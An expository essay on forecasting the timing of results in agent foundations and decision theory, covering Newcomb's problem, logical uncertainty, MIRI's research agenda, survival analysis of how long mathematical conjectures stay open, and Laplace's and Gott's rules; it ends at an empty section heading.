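# Forecasting when results in agent foundations and decision theory will arrive

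## The open problems and what it means to forecast them

Agent foundations research seeks exact mathematical accounts of reasoning, choice and goals in agents. An agent is anything that selects actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company or a chess program. Much of the work comes from people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence and doubt that anyone can make it safe while the ideas of a good decision and a reasonable belief remain vague. Forecasting the field means predicting when its results will arrive, or how likely they are to arrive by a given date.

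The methods are mathematical and involve almost no experiments. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes the work as reading mathematics books, pacing about, and trying to state and prove theorems, and admits that researchers are "still working out what mathematical objects are the right ones". The field is also small. Iliad's *Announcing*, which invites applications to a five-day conference on the subject in March 2026, gives a planned attendance of about 35 people.

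### Choosing when someone can predict the choice

Decision theory is the study of which option a rational agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. Its best-known hard case comes from the physicist William Newcomb and was published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed which the agent will choose. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all of this.

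| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already acted, so the contents cannot change now, and taking both pays $1,000 more whatever the contents are. The argument for taking one box is that each outcome should be weighted by its probability given the choice. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent who takes one box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and an agent who takes both can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

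Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about which probability belongs in the sum. Evidential decision theorists use the probability of the prediction *given* the choice, since the choice is strong evidence about what the predictor did. Causal decision theorists say the choice cannot cause a past prediction, so the probability of finding the million must be the same, *q*, in both rows. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 × *q*, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is.

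People who favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem point out that they end up rich. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the usual reply, that the problem is an odd case that rewards irrationality. Some causal decision theorists also concede that, before the predictor makes its prediction, it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though the act itself is irrational. Philosophers still disagree after half a century of debate. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% taking one.

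### Probabilities for facts that logic already settles

Yuan (2016) opens *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* by asking what the 10^100th digit of pi is, and gives the natural answer, a probability of about 1/10 for each digit from 0 to 9. This answer is sensible but also strange, because the definition of pi fixes the digit and nothing about it is random. This is an example of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic or computation already settles.

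Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such a reasoner would give the true digit probability 1 and the other nine probability 0. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, illustrate the problem with a box containing a contraption of ramps and levers. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Textbook probability can describe the uncertainty of a person who does not know which contraption is in the box, but not that of a person who has the full blueprint and still cannot work out where the ball will go.

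Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, argues that mathematicians update their confidence in a conjecture in a broadly Bayesian way as evidence comes in, and that this confidence concerns the likely existence of a *reason* for the statement more than its truth. Confidence in a conjecture is different from a forecast about its proof. A mathematician can be 99% sure that a statement is true and think it 5% likely that anyone will prove it within ten years.

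### The 2014 agenda

Soares and Fallenstein wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and their agenda is the nearest thing the field has to an official list of open problems. It first appeared on 23 December 2014, with MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), under another title. It has six groups of problems:

- Realistic world-models. How should an agent learn about a world that contains the agent? In 1964 Ray Solomonoff gave an exact version of the learning problem for a predictor that sits outside its world and receives one bit at a time. For an agent inside the world, nobody had an equivalent.
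- Decision theory. What makes an action the best one available, and what does it mean to speak of what "would happen" if the agent did something it will not in fact do?
- Logical uncertainty. What probabilities should a reasoner with limited computing power give to statements it can neither prove nor refute?
- Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. How can an agent come to trust a successor cleverer than itself, when it cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do?
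- Error-tolerant design. Can an agent have preferences that lead it to shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a motive to press the button or to guard it?
- Value specification. How can a system learn what its operators want from examples, when a training set full of happy people might teach it to value anything human-shaped that smiles?

The earlier version, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* by Soares and Fallenstein, headed its last group of topics "The Value Learning Problem". They chose topics on which they thought people could make immediate progress, but said it was "less clear" whether anyone could solve them fully.

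### Well-posed and unformalised problems

A well-posed problem has an exact statement and an agreed test of what counts as a solution. One example, related to Yuan's puzzle, is whether pi is normal in base 10. A number is normal in base 10 if, in the long run, every block of digits appears as often as every other block of the same length, so that each single digit makes up a tenth of the expansion, each pair a hundredth, and so on. Yuan called the question about pi wide open in 2016. It may be extremely hard, but a proof either way would settle it, and other mathematicians or a proof-checking program could confirm the proof, so we could date the solution.

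Part of the work on an unformalised problem is finding the right exact statement of it. Soares and Fallenstein's problem of logical counterfactuals is an example. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. To choose well against a perfect copy of itself, a computer program needs to know what would happen if it cooperated. If it holds the other player's move constant, defecting looks best. But the copy runs the same code and will make the same move, so the imagined world in which one cooperates ought to be a world in which both do. It is harder to say what counts as a copy. Soares and Fallenstein ask about an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, and about one that makes the same move only 98% of the time. They then ask whether anyone can formalise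 such counterfactuals "in a satisfactory way", but a proof checker can't test whether a formalisation is satisfactory. The essay *Why Agent Foundations?* includes similar questions, such as "how does an agent model a world bigger than itself?"

Such problems lack a clear completion date partly because an answer can be exact without being widely accepted. Causal decision theory has had precise formulas since at least 1978, when Allan Gibbard and William Harper published theirs, but the formulas did not end the argument over Newcomb's problem. The requirements can also change. For logical uncertainty, Soares and Fallenstein wanted a good initial assignment of probabilities to mathematical sentences that a limited reasoner could at least approximate. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined an attractive candidate in 2013, and in the same year Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no computation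 can approximate it. Anyone who had predicted "a satisfactory assignment by 2013" could have claimed to be half right, while a critic could have said that the problem had just become harder. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that it was not yet clear which properties were desirable or possible in such an assignment.

Researchers also differ over how much theory they need. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, separate several aims that advocates of this work have tended to conflate. For some, it is enough to become less confused about agency ("deconfusion"), with or without a final theory. A more demanding aim is a theory precise enough to build at least one advanced agent from scratch. The most demanding is a theory that predicts roughly how any agent will behave, including one that nobody designed to be understood. The same theorems could achieve deconfusion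 while being only a start on predicting how agents behave. Rice and Manheim also note that none of the established disciplines the work draws on has fully evaluated it, so none is in a position to judge whether it has succeeded.

In computer chess, the right formulation did arrive. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a machine follows fixed steps and no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution, which was to lay out every continuation as a branching tree and work backwards from the final positions to find the best move. No computer could build the whole tree, but engineers now knew what their programs should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein use this story as a model for what they hope to achieve. It is a little discouraging for forecasters, because anyone trying to predict in 1836 when Shannon's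 idea would arrive would have needed to have most of the idea already.

A forecaster can avoid some of this difficulty by predicting a checkable substitute for the real goal, such as a published theorem with stated properties or a majority for one view in a named survey. The forecast then has a clear outcome, but it remains an open question whether that outcome amounts to a solution.

### The vocabulary of forecasting

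A timing forecast is a date, or a probability of success by a date, stated before anyone knows the outcome. For example, a forecaster might give a 40% chance that a problem will be solved by the end of 2035. Saying that it will be solved "eventually" is not a timing forecast, because no observation could count against it.

Forecasters usually start with a reference class, the set of past cases they compare the new case to, and its base rate, which is how often or how fast the event happened in those cases. The choice of class can determine the forecast, and it is disputed for agent foundations. Altair compares the field to the theory of computation, for which Alan Turing found exact definitions in 1936. A critic replying to the post objected that computation may be "a one-off in terms of how nice it is to formalize", and that many other intuitive notions have proved hard to formalize.

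The hazard rate is the chance that a problem still open is solved in the next year. The half-life is the time it takes to solve half the problems in a set. If the hazard rate stays at 2%, the share still open after *t* years is 0.98^*t*, so about 18% of the problems are solved in the first ten years and the half-life is about 34 years.

Censoring is the gap in the data left by open problems, because nobody knows yet how long they will take to solve. Suppose that mathematicians posed ten problems forty years ago and solved four of them, after 5, 12, 20 and 30 years. The average wait for those four is just under 17 years, but it excludes the six problems still open after 40 years. Counting the years each of the ten problems was open gives four solutions in 307 problem-years, a hazard rate of about 1.3% and a half-life of about 53 years. Counting only the four solved problems gives a half-life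 of about 11 years.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely will happen.

### Scoring a forecast

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced what is now called the Brier score to grade weather forecasts. In its most common form, the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an 80% chance to a proof by 2030 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the proof arrives by then and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who gives every event a 50% chance always scores 0.25.

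Squaring the error means that forecasters get the best (lowest) average score by stating an event's true chance. If that chance is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the average score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term reflects how unpredictable the event is, and the forecaster can't change it. The second term is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

The more accurate forecaster gets the better score only on average. Suppose a conjecture has a 20% chance of being resolved within ten years, and one forecaster correctly says 20% while another says 10%. There is an 80% chance that the conjecture will still be unresolved after ten years, in which case the forecaster who said 10% gets the better (lower) score, 0.01 against 0.04. Even after fifty separate forecasts of this kind, the worse forecaster comes out ahead about 19% of the time.

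Fifty is a large number for problems that take decades to solve. A mathematician who makes ten-year forecasts may see only a few of them reach their deadlines in a career, and those few may not be independent, since one new method can settle several conjectures at once.

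## How long famous mathematical conjectures have stayed open

A forecaster can check only a few ten-year forecasts in a career, so several people have looked to the past. They list conjectures, record when each was posed and when, if ever, it was settled, and use the waiting times to predict how long today's open problems will last. Unlike a poll of experts, this method requires knowing only a problem's fame and age. The main attempts are a 2010 magazine article, a 2012 academic paper that re-examined it, and a dataset that AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, started in 2014 and updated in 2020.

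### Eighteen solved problems

The article and the paper both contain predictions of when someone would settle P versus NP, the best-known open question in computer science. The question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For example, checking a completed sudoku is easy, but nobody knows a quick way to complete very large ones. Stephen Cook stated the question precisely in 1971, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

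*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) describes an estimate by Arbesman and Courtland in the 25 December 2010 issue of *New Scientist*. They recorded how long 18 solved problems had stayed open and calculated roughly what share had been solved within any given number of years. From this they put the chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024 at about 50%. If they counted P versus NP as open from 1971, about half the problems in their sample had been solved within 53 years.

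One reader objected on the magazine's website that Arbesman and Courtland had looked only at solved problems. A letter in the issue of 2 February 2011 argued that using one distribution for all periods assumes mathematics worked the same way throughout, when there are now far more mathematicians, and they have computers and more theorems to build on. Both objections also apply, in varying degrees, to the later studies.

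### A constant rate for 144 conjectures

Hisano and Sornette wanted a sample that included unsolved conjectures. They started from Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures, searched for the original sources, and dropped 16 whose dates they could not establish. By January 2012, mathematicians had proved or disproved 60 of the remaining 144, and the other 84 were still open.

The simplest model of such data is a constant hazard rate, λ. The share of conjectures still open *t* years after someone posed them is then *e*^(−λ*t*), the mean wait is 1/λ, and the half-life is 0.693/λ. The model has no memory, so a conjecture that has resisted for two centuries is exactly as likely to fall next year as one posed last week. (Laplace's rule, by contrast, lowers the chance as a problem ages.)

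λ is harder to estimate because the supply of conjectures has grown. Hisano and Sornette found that the number in their list rose by about 2% a year, tripling every 55 years, close to the growth rate of the world's population. Most conjectures are therefore fairly recent and can't yet have had a long wait. If *f*(τ) is the true distribution of waits and new conjectures grow at rate *a*, the waits among solved problems follow *f*(τ) × *e*^(−*a*τ). At 2% growth, this factor cuts the number of 100-year waits to about 14% of what a steady supply would have produced.

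When they compared the data with this theory, fewer conjectures had medium-length waits than it predicted. They discarded all times below 20 years, where they thought the list was least complete. The waits of the solved conjectures and the ages of the open ones then followed almost the same curve, as they should if the hazard rate is constant. Finally, they simulated histories of mathematics in which conjectures arrive at an increasing rate and each gets a random time to proof. They adjusted the settings until the results resembled the real data, including its ratio of 42 settled conjectures to 80 open ones. The constant hazard rate that fit best was 0.01 a year.

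A shortcut gives nearly the same answer. If conjectures have grown at rate *a* for a long time, the number of settled ones also grows at rate *a*, so mathematicians settle *a* × (settled) conjectures each year. By the definition of the hazard rate they also settle λ × (open). Setting the two equal gives

λ = *a* × settled / open = 0.02 × 42 / 80 ≈ 0.0105.

The counts of 42 and 80 apparently exclude times shorter than 20 years. Using all 144 conjectures, 60 settled and 84 open, would give a rate of 0.0143 per year and a half-life of 49 years instead of 69, so discarding the short times changes the estimate considerably.

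### Where the 41% came from

As a best guess, Hisano and Sornette gave a 41% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. They do not show their working, but their constant rate reproduces the figure if the count starts in 1971, 53 years before the deadline:

1 − *e*^(−0.01 × 53) ≈ 0.41.

This is the chance that a newly posed problem falls within 53 years. By 2012, however, P versus NP had already survived 41 of those years. A forecaster who knew that, and who accepted the constant rate, should have counted only the 12 years that remained:

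1 − *e*^(−0.01 × 12) ≈ 0.11.

So the model supported a forecast of about 11%, roughly a quarter of the published number. The same correction would reduce *New Scientist*'s 50% to about 17%, if that figure was also measured from 1971 and the rate was constant.

Hisano and Sornette write that they combined the rate of 0.01 with the growth in the number of mathematicians, but their published figure matches the calculation with no growth. If the hazard rate had been 0.01 in 1971 and had risen by 2% a year with the size of the profession, the chance by 2024 would have been 61%.

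Counting from the beginning also makes the forecast depend on when the problem is said to have begun. Lipton and Regan (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, point out that the problem could be dated to 1956, when Kurt Gödel raised it in a letter to John von Neumann. With that date, the calculation that gave 41% gives 49%. The 11% does not change, because under a constant rate a problem's age does not affect how much longer it is likely to stay open.

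*Reflections on the Millennium Problems* (Trefethen, 2026) listed P versus NP as still unsolved in August 2026. The Brier scores are 0.25 for the forecast of 50%, 0.17 for 41% and 0.01 for 11%. A single outcome is weak evidence about the method, and the stronger criticism of the 41% is that it is a forecast for the wrong question.

### The Kaplan–Meier curve

AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool in medical statistics, where the same difficulty arises whenever a study ends with some patients still alive. The method estimates the share of cases that survive to each age without assuming a constant rate or any other particular curve. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains that the method multiplies together the chances of surviving each successive interval, and counts each patient for as long as researchers know the event has not happened.

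Suppose a list has six conjectures. Mathematicians solved three of them, after 10, 30 and 60 years. The other three are still open after 20, 40 and 80 years.

| Age in years | What happens | Conjectures under observation just before | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One solved | 6 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 20 | One leaves, still open | 5 | 83% |
| 30 | One solved | 4 | 83% × 3/4 = 62.5% |
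| 40 | One leaves, still open | 3 | 62.5% |
| 60 | One solved | 2 | 62.5% × 1/2 = 31% |
| 80 | One leaves, still open | 1 | 31% |

The curve drops only when someone solves a conjecture. When a conjecture leaves the group still open, fewer remain, so each later solution causes a bigger drop. Here the curve first falls below 50% at 60 years, whereas the median wait among the three solved conjectures is 30 years.

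In 2014, AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates when people posed and resolved them, and in 2020 it updated their status. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal (2020) reports that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years closely fitted the Kaplan–Meier estimate of how long they stayed open. The paper's summary gives the half-life as "about 100 years".

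The long end of the curve is less reliable than the beginning. Clark and colleagues warn that the estimate usually becomes very uncertain there because few cases are left. The AI Impacts curve reached zero at 750 years, and the group left that point out of the fit because the spreadsheet function uses logarithms, which are undefined at zero. The function gives every other point equal weight, so a few very old conjectures can influence the half-life as much as many recent ones.

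A deeper problem is that the method works only if the cases that leave the sample have the same prospects as those that stay. As an example of where this fails, Clark and colleagues describe patients who quit a trial because the drug is making them ill. An open conjecture leaves the sample at age 30 because someone posed it 30 years ago. The method therefore assumes that conjectures from the 1990s have the same chances at each age as conjectures from the 1850s, which is the assumption criticized in the letter to *New Scientist*.

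### The estimates on one scale

Hisano and Sornette report a mean wait of 100 years, and Bergal reports a half-life of about 100 years. These estimates are not equivalent. When the hazard rate is constant, the mean is 1.44 times the half-life because a few problems stay open for a very long time.

| Study | Hazard rate per year | Half-life | Mean wait | Chance that an open problem falls within ten years |
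|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbesman and Courtland, if they counted from 1971 | 0.013 | 53 years | 76 years | 12% |
| Hisano and Sornette | 0.010 | 69 years | 100 years | 10% |
| Bergal | 0.006 | 117 years | 169 years | 6% |

The first row assumes a constant rate, which Arbesman and Courtland may not have done. The highest rate is a little over twice the lowest. A single problem's chance of being resolved within ten years is 12% at the highest rate and 6% at the lowest.

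The Millennium Prize Problems offer a small test on later data. All seven were open in 2000, and by August 2026 mathematicians had solved only the Poincaré conjecture, as Trefethen notes. The expected number of solutions over those 26 years is about 2.0 at an annual rate of 0.013, 1.6 at 0.010, and 1.0 at 0.006, so one solution is compatible with all three rates.

### How conjectures get onto the lists

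By Hisano and Sornette's numbers, counting only solved problems makes mathematics seem to move three times as fast as it does. If the number of conjectures grows by 2% a year and the hazard rate for solving them is 1% a year, the waits among solved problems follow an exponential distribution with a rate of 3% a year. Those waits have a mean of 33 years and a median of 23, while the true mean is 100 years and the true median 69.

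A real list shows a similar pattern. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists 61 conjectures proved since 1960 and leaves out those that were false or still open. The dates in its table give a median wait of 33 years. The mean is about 55 years, largely because of three very old problems: Fermat's Last Theorem, the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, and Goldbach's weak conjecture on sums of three primes.

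Fame has the opposite effect. Lists of conjectures include few that were settled quickly, partly because mathematicians do not regard an easy question as much of a conjecture. A column in Quanta Magazine (2019) suggests that if a conjecture is settled within a few months, its creator should perhaps have thought about it longer before announcing it. Kang and colleagues' table has only two conjectures that stayed open for less than five years. Hisano and Sornette suspect that their list lacks many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to settle, since people usually record a problem only if it has resisted many attempts or plays an important part in mathematics.

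The cut at 20 years suggests that the sample is missing recent open conjectures. If it reduced the sample from 60 settled and 84 open conjectures to 42 and 80, it removed 30% of the settled ones but only about 5% of the open ones. If conjectures were settled at a constant rate, it should have removed the same proportion of each group. A conjecture that has been open for only ten years has had little time to become famous for being hard, whereas one solved after ten years may become famous for the solution.

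Bergal adds that people may forget old conjectures that nobody solved and are more likely to remember very recent solutions. Both effects would make conjectures seem to be solved faster than they are, whereas the shortage of easy problems on the lists makes progress look slower. Nobody has measured how much these biases offset each other. The bias from fame distorts a forecast less when the problem is itself famous and old, like P versus NP. For a question posed last year, a rate from these lists is probably too low, because many new questions turn out to be easy and never appear on them.

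Some problems labeled "open" may have been solved long ago, and each such mistake makes the estimated rate at which problems are solved too low. The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains an online index of problems posed by Paul Erdős, with 685 of 1,105 marked open on 31 October 2025. Sawhney and Sellke, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), explain that the label roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one. Mislabeling is probably less of a problem for famous conjectures, since a proof of one would be hard to miss.

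### A growing profession and too little data

More mathematicians should mean faster proofs, unless they also spread their effort over more problems. Hisano and Sornette's data are consistent with each mathematician posing about as many conjectures as in the past, so the number of people per conjecture may have barely changed. But the total number of solutions in their list grew by about 3.5% a year, while the total number of conjectures grew by 2%. If an open conjecture's chance of being solved each year were constant, the two totals would eventually grow at the same pace, so that chance may have been rising. The gap could also appear if people remember recent solutions better.

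Kang and colleagues averaged how long the conjectures proved in each year had been open, and found no significant change since 1960. They take this as a sign that human knowledge has grown at a steady pace. The result is weak evidence for a constant hazard rate, because the waits in a list of solved problems depend on how old the available problems are as well as on how quickly mathematicians solve them. With only 32 noisy yearly averages, the tests could also have missed a moderate change.

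Hisano and Sornette conclude that their project failed. They write that the process changes too much over time and that there is "too little data" for a meaningful conclusion. They offer the rate of 0.01 only as the simplest model that they "cannot really reject", and the 41% as what they would say if they had to guess. They published the study in *The Mathematical Intelligencer* in 2013 as *Challenges to the Assessment of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures*. Lipton and Regan also stress that the conclusions are negative.

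The simulations show that the data can settle little. Hisano and Sornette tried three other families of curve besides the constant rate and found no significant difference in fit among the four. The paper gives the settings for each curve but not what they imply for P versus NP, which is calculated in the next table.

| Curve | Mean wait | Median wait | Chance of a solution within 53 years of 1971 | Chance by 2024 if still open in 2012 |
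|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate (exponential) | 100 years | 69 years | 41% | 11% |
| Lognormal | 137 years | 67 years | 42% | 12% |
| Inverse Gaussian | 72 years | 60 years | 42% | 21% |
| Burr type III | Infinite | 15 years | 68% | 9% |

The Burr curve has an infinite mean because it gives so much probability to extremely long waits. Its median is short because it places 55% of solutions in the first twenty years, a period that Hisano and Sornette had cut from the data. Their sample therefore cannot show whether half of all conjectures are solved within 15 years or within 69.

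## Forecasting from a problem's age alone

A forecaster who distrusts lists of old conjectures can try using only the time that one problem has been open. The basic method comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. For an open problem, each year without a solution corresponds to a day on which the sun rose.

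### Laplace's rule

Treat each year as a trial with a fixed chance *p* of a solution. Nobody knows *p*, so Laplace's rule starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Picture *p* as a random point on a line from 0 to 1, and each year as another random point on the same line. A year brings a solution if its point lands below *p*. The problem therefore survives *n* years only if *p* is the lowest of the *n* + 1 points. Each point is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance of this is 1/(*n* + 1). By the same argument, the chance of surviving *n* + *m* years is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing gives the chance that a problem already open for *n* years lasts *m* more:

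(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

For a single year this is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so the chance of a solution next year is 1/(*n* + 2). P versus NP, dated from Cook's statement of it in 1971, had gone unsolved for 55 yearly trials by 2026. Laplace's rule gives it a 1.8% chance of being solved in the next year and a 15% chance in the next ten. Each year without a solution makes a high *p* less plausible, so the forecast drops as the problem gets older.

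The argument does not require trials to last a year, and the choice of trial length matters when the problem is young. The next table gives the chance of a solution within the coming year.

| Time open so far | Yearly trials | Monthly trials | Daily trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 92% | 99.7% |
| 1 year | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| 10 years | 8.3% | 9.0% | 9.1% |
| 55 years | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

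In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) trace the discrepancy to the starting assumption. In their example, two seismologists study a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet too. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. Before looking at any records, the first had implicitly given a quiet decade a chance of 1/2 and the second a chance of 1/11.

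Their repair is to make the trials ever shorter. With *k* trials a year, a problem that has been open for *T* years lasts another *t* years with probability (*kT* + 1)/(*k*(*T* + *t*) + 1). As *k* grows, the two 1s stop mattering and the answer settles at

*T*/(*T* + *t*).

The units now cancel, so measuring in years or in days gives the same forecast. Sevilla and Erdil derive the same formula from a much-simplified version of Solomonoff's theory of prediction. In their version, the possible worlds are programs that print some number of zeros and then ones forever.

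Sevilla and Erdil first tried a prior that treats all time scales alike, but when no success has yet been seen, it absurdly implies that none will ever come. The formula avoids this by in effect adding one imaginary success to the record, which they warn makes very low rates look artificially unlikely. The formula is therefore too optimistic about a problem that was always likely to take a long time, and it is unsuitable for forecasting much further ahead than the record reaches back.

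### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott arrived at the same formula in 1993 by a different route. Suppose that we come across a problem at a random moment of its life, so that the fraction *u* of its life already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If its age is *t*, its whole life is *t*/*u* and its remaining life is *t*(1 − *u*)/*u*. This is more than *m* exactly when *u* is less than *t*/(*t* + *m*), and the chance of that is

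*t*/(*t* + *m*).

Lipton and Regan apply this reasoning to P versus NP in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*. They call it the Doomsday Argument, after its use to estimate how long humanity will last. They date the problem from Gödel's letter of 1956, which made it 63 years old when they wrote in 2019. The argument gives a 75% chance (63/84) that the problem remains unsolved for at least 21 more years, and a 25% chance (63/252) that it remains unsolved for at least 189 more. So there is a 50% chance that the solution comes between 2040 and 2208. The 90% range runs from about 2022 to 3216, which is too wide to be much use in planning research.

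They also show how much the forecast depends on hearing of the problem at a random time. Regan heard of P versus NP in 1979, when it was eight years old if dated from Cook's 1971 paper, and Gott's rule would then have given a 75% chance of a solution by 2003. Lipton heard of it within months of its being posed, and the rule would then have given it roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of still being open in 2019. Lipton and Regan say that the timing of Lipton's discovery was not random. People who work in a field hear about its new problems early, while the public mostly hears about problems that have become famous by staying unsolved for a long time.

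Even meeting the problem at a random point in its life doesn't quite justify the forecast. The derivation shows that the rule works on average over all the ages at which people might meet the problem. Applying it to a problem known to be 63 years old also requires assuming that, before we learned its age, we thought a life of decades, centuries or millennia equally likely. That assumption doesn't fit anyone who has seen the records of past conjectures, because those records are evidence about how long problems last.

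### The conflict with a constant rate

Under Gott's rule, a problem that has been open for *t* years has about a 1/*t* chance of being solved in the next year, which is roughly 5% at age 20 and 0.5% at age 200. The next table compares this with the constant rate of 0.01 a year that Hisano and Sornette fitted.

| Age of the problem | Solved within 10 years, Gott | Solved within 10 years, constant | Solved within 50 years, Gott | Solved within 50 years, constant |
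|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 50% | 10% | 83% | 39% |
| 50 years | 17% | 10% | 50% | 39% |
| 100 years | 9% | 10% | 33% | 39% |
| 200 years | 5% | 10% | 20% | 39% |
| 400 years | 2% | 10% | 11% | 39% |

Lipton and Regan put the start of the conflict at age 87. Gott's rule then gives a 75% chance that the problem lasts at least 29 more years, and a 1% yearly chance of a solution gives slightly less, 0.99^29 = 74.7%. From there the gap keeps widening, because Gott's yearly chance goes on falling towards zero. A problem that is 300 years old has a 75% chance of lasting another century under Gott's rule and a 37% chance under the constant rate. (They also run the comparison at 2% a year, where the conflict starts at age 43. But that is how fast Hisano and Sornette's list of conjectures grew, not how fast mathematicians solved them.)

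The two forecasts differ because the constant rate suits someone who knows how hard the problem is, while Gott's rule suits someone who has no idea and must infer it from how long the problem has stayed open. Suppose that half of all new conjectures are easy, with a 5% chance of being solved each year, and half are hard, with a 0.2% chance. The average yearly chance starts at 2.6%. After fifty years mathematicians have solved most of the easy ones, and the average for those still open has dropped to about 0.6%, although no conjecture has become harder.

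The records count against both rules, Gott's at young ages and the constant annual rate at very old ones. Gott's rule predicts that half of the conjectures still open at age 20 will be resolved by age 40, while the exponential curve that Bergal fitted gives only 11%. Part of that gap must come from the lists, which omit many quickly solved questions, but the gap is large. Lipton and Regan note that the honeycomb conjecture, that hexagons divide the plane into equal areas with the least total boundary, was on record by 36 BCE. Thomas Hales proved it in 1999. If a problem had a constant 1% chance of being solved each year, the chance of it staying open that long would be less than one in 500 million. Either some problems are much harder than others, or a year in antiquity, when very few mathematicians were at work, should count for less than a modern one.

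### Counting effort instead of years

Years may then be the wrong thing to count. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Prioritising under uncertainty*, a talk at All Souls College, Oxford, took up problems whose difficulty nobody can guess even roughly. In a companion essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt gives proving or refuting Goldbach's conjecture as one example and building an economical fusion reactor as another. The model assumes that each problem has a difficulty *D* and falls once people have spent *D* units of resources on it. If we have no idea of the scale of *D*, and people have already spent *z* units without success, the chance that the problem also survives until the total reaches *y* is

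(*z*/*y*)^α.

This is a Pareto distribution. α sets how quickly the chance of survival falls, and the next unit of effort has a probability of about α/*z* of solving the problem. Setting α = 1 gives Gott's rule, with effort in place of age. Cotton-Barratt sees no way to work out α from first principles, but suggests estimating it from a broad class of solved problems.

A rough upper limit on a problem's difficulty changes the forecast a great deal. Cotton-Barratt's simpler alternative is to pick a lowest and a highest plausible difficulty and treat every doubling of effort between them as equally likely to bring success. Suppose a problem needs between 100 and 100,000 years of one researcher's work. Before any work is done, each doubling in that range has a 10% chance of solving it. If 1,000 researcher-years pass without success, the next doubling has a 15% chance, compared with 50% under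 Gott's rule.

Measuring age in effort can also reconcile Gott's rule with a constant rate. Suppose that each year people do 2% more work on a problem than the year before. Once the problem is old, the total effort spent on it also grows by about 2% a year, so the yearly chance of a solution is constant, at about 2% × α. With α = 0.5 this is 1% a year, Hisano and Sornette's rate. While the problem is young, each year adds a large share of the total effort so far, and the yearly chance is closer to α divided by the problem's age. I would not rely on the match with Hisano and Sornette's rate, since 0.5 is simply the value that produces it. The effort spent on each problem may also not have grown at all, if the number of conjectures has grown as fast as the number of mathematicians.

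One fault of the Pareto model is that it leaves a real chance of success at every moment, even when everyone working on the problem can see that it is far from solved. Another is that it assumes a solution exists. Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen, whose working paper on general-purpose AI appears in MIRI's *New Paper*, used the same distribution for a more modest forecast of when researchers would first have a clear idea of how much work remained. They compared this to predicting when an aircraft will start to taxi rather than when it will take off.

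### Semi-informative priors

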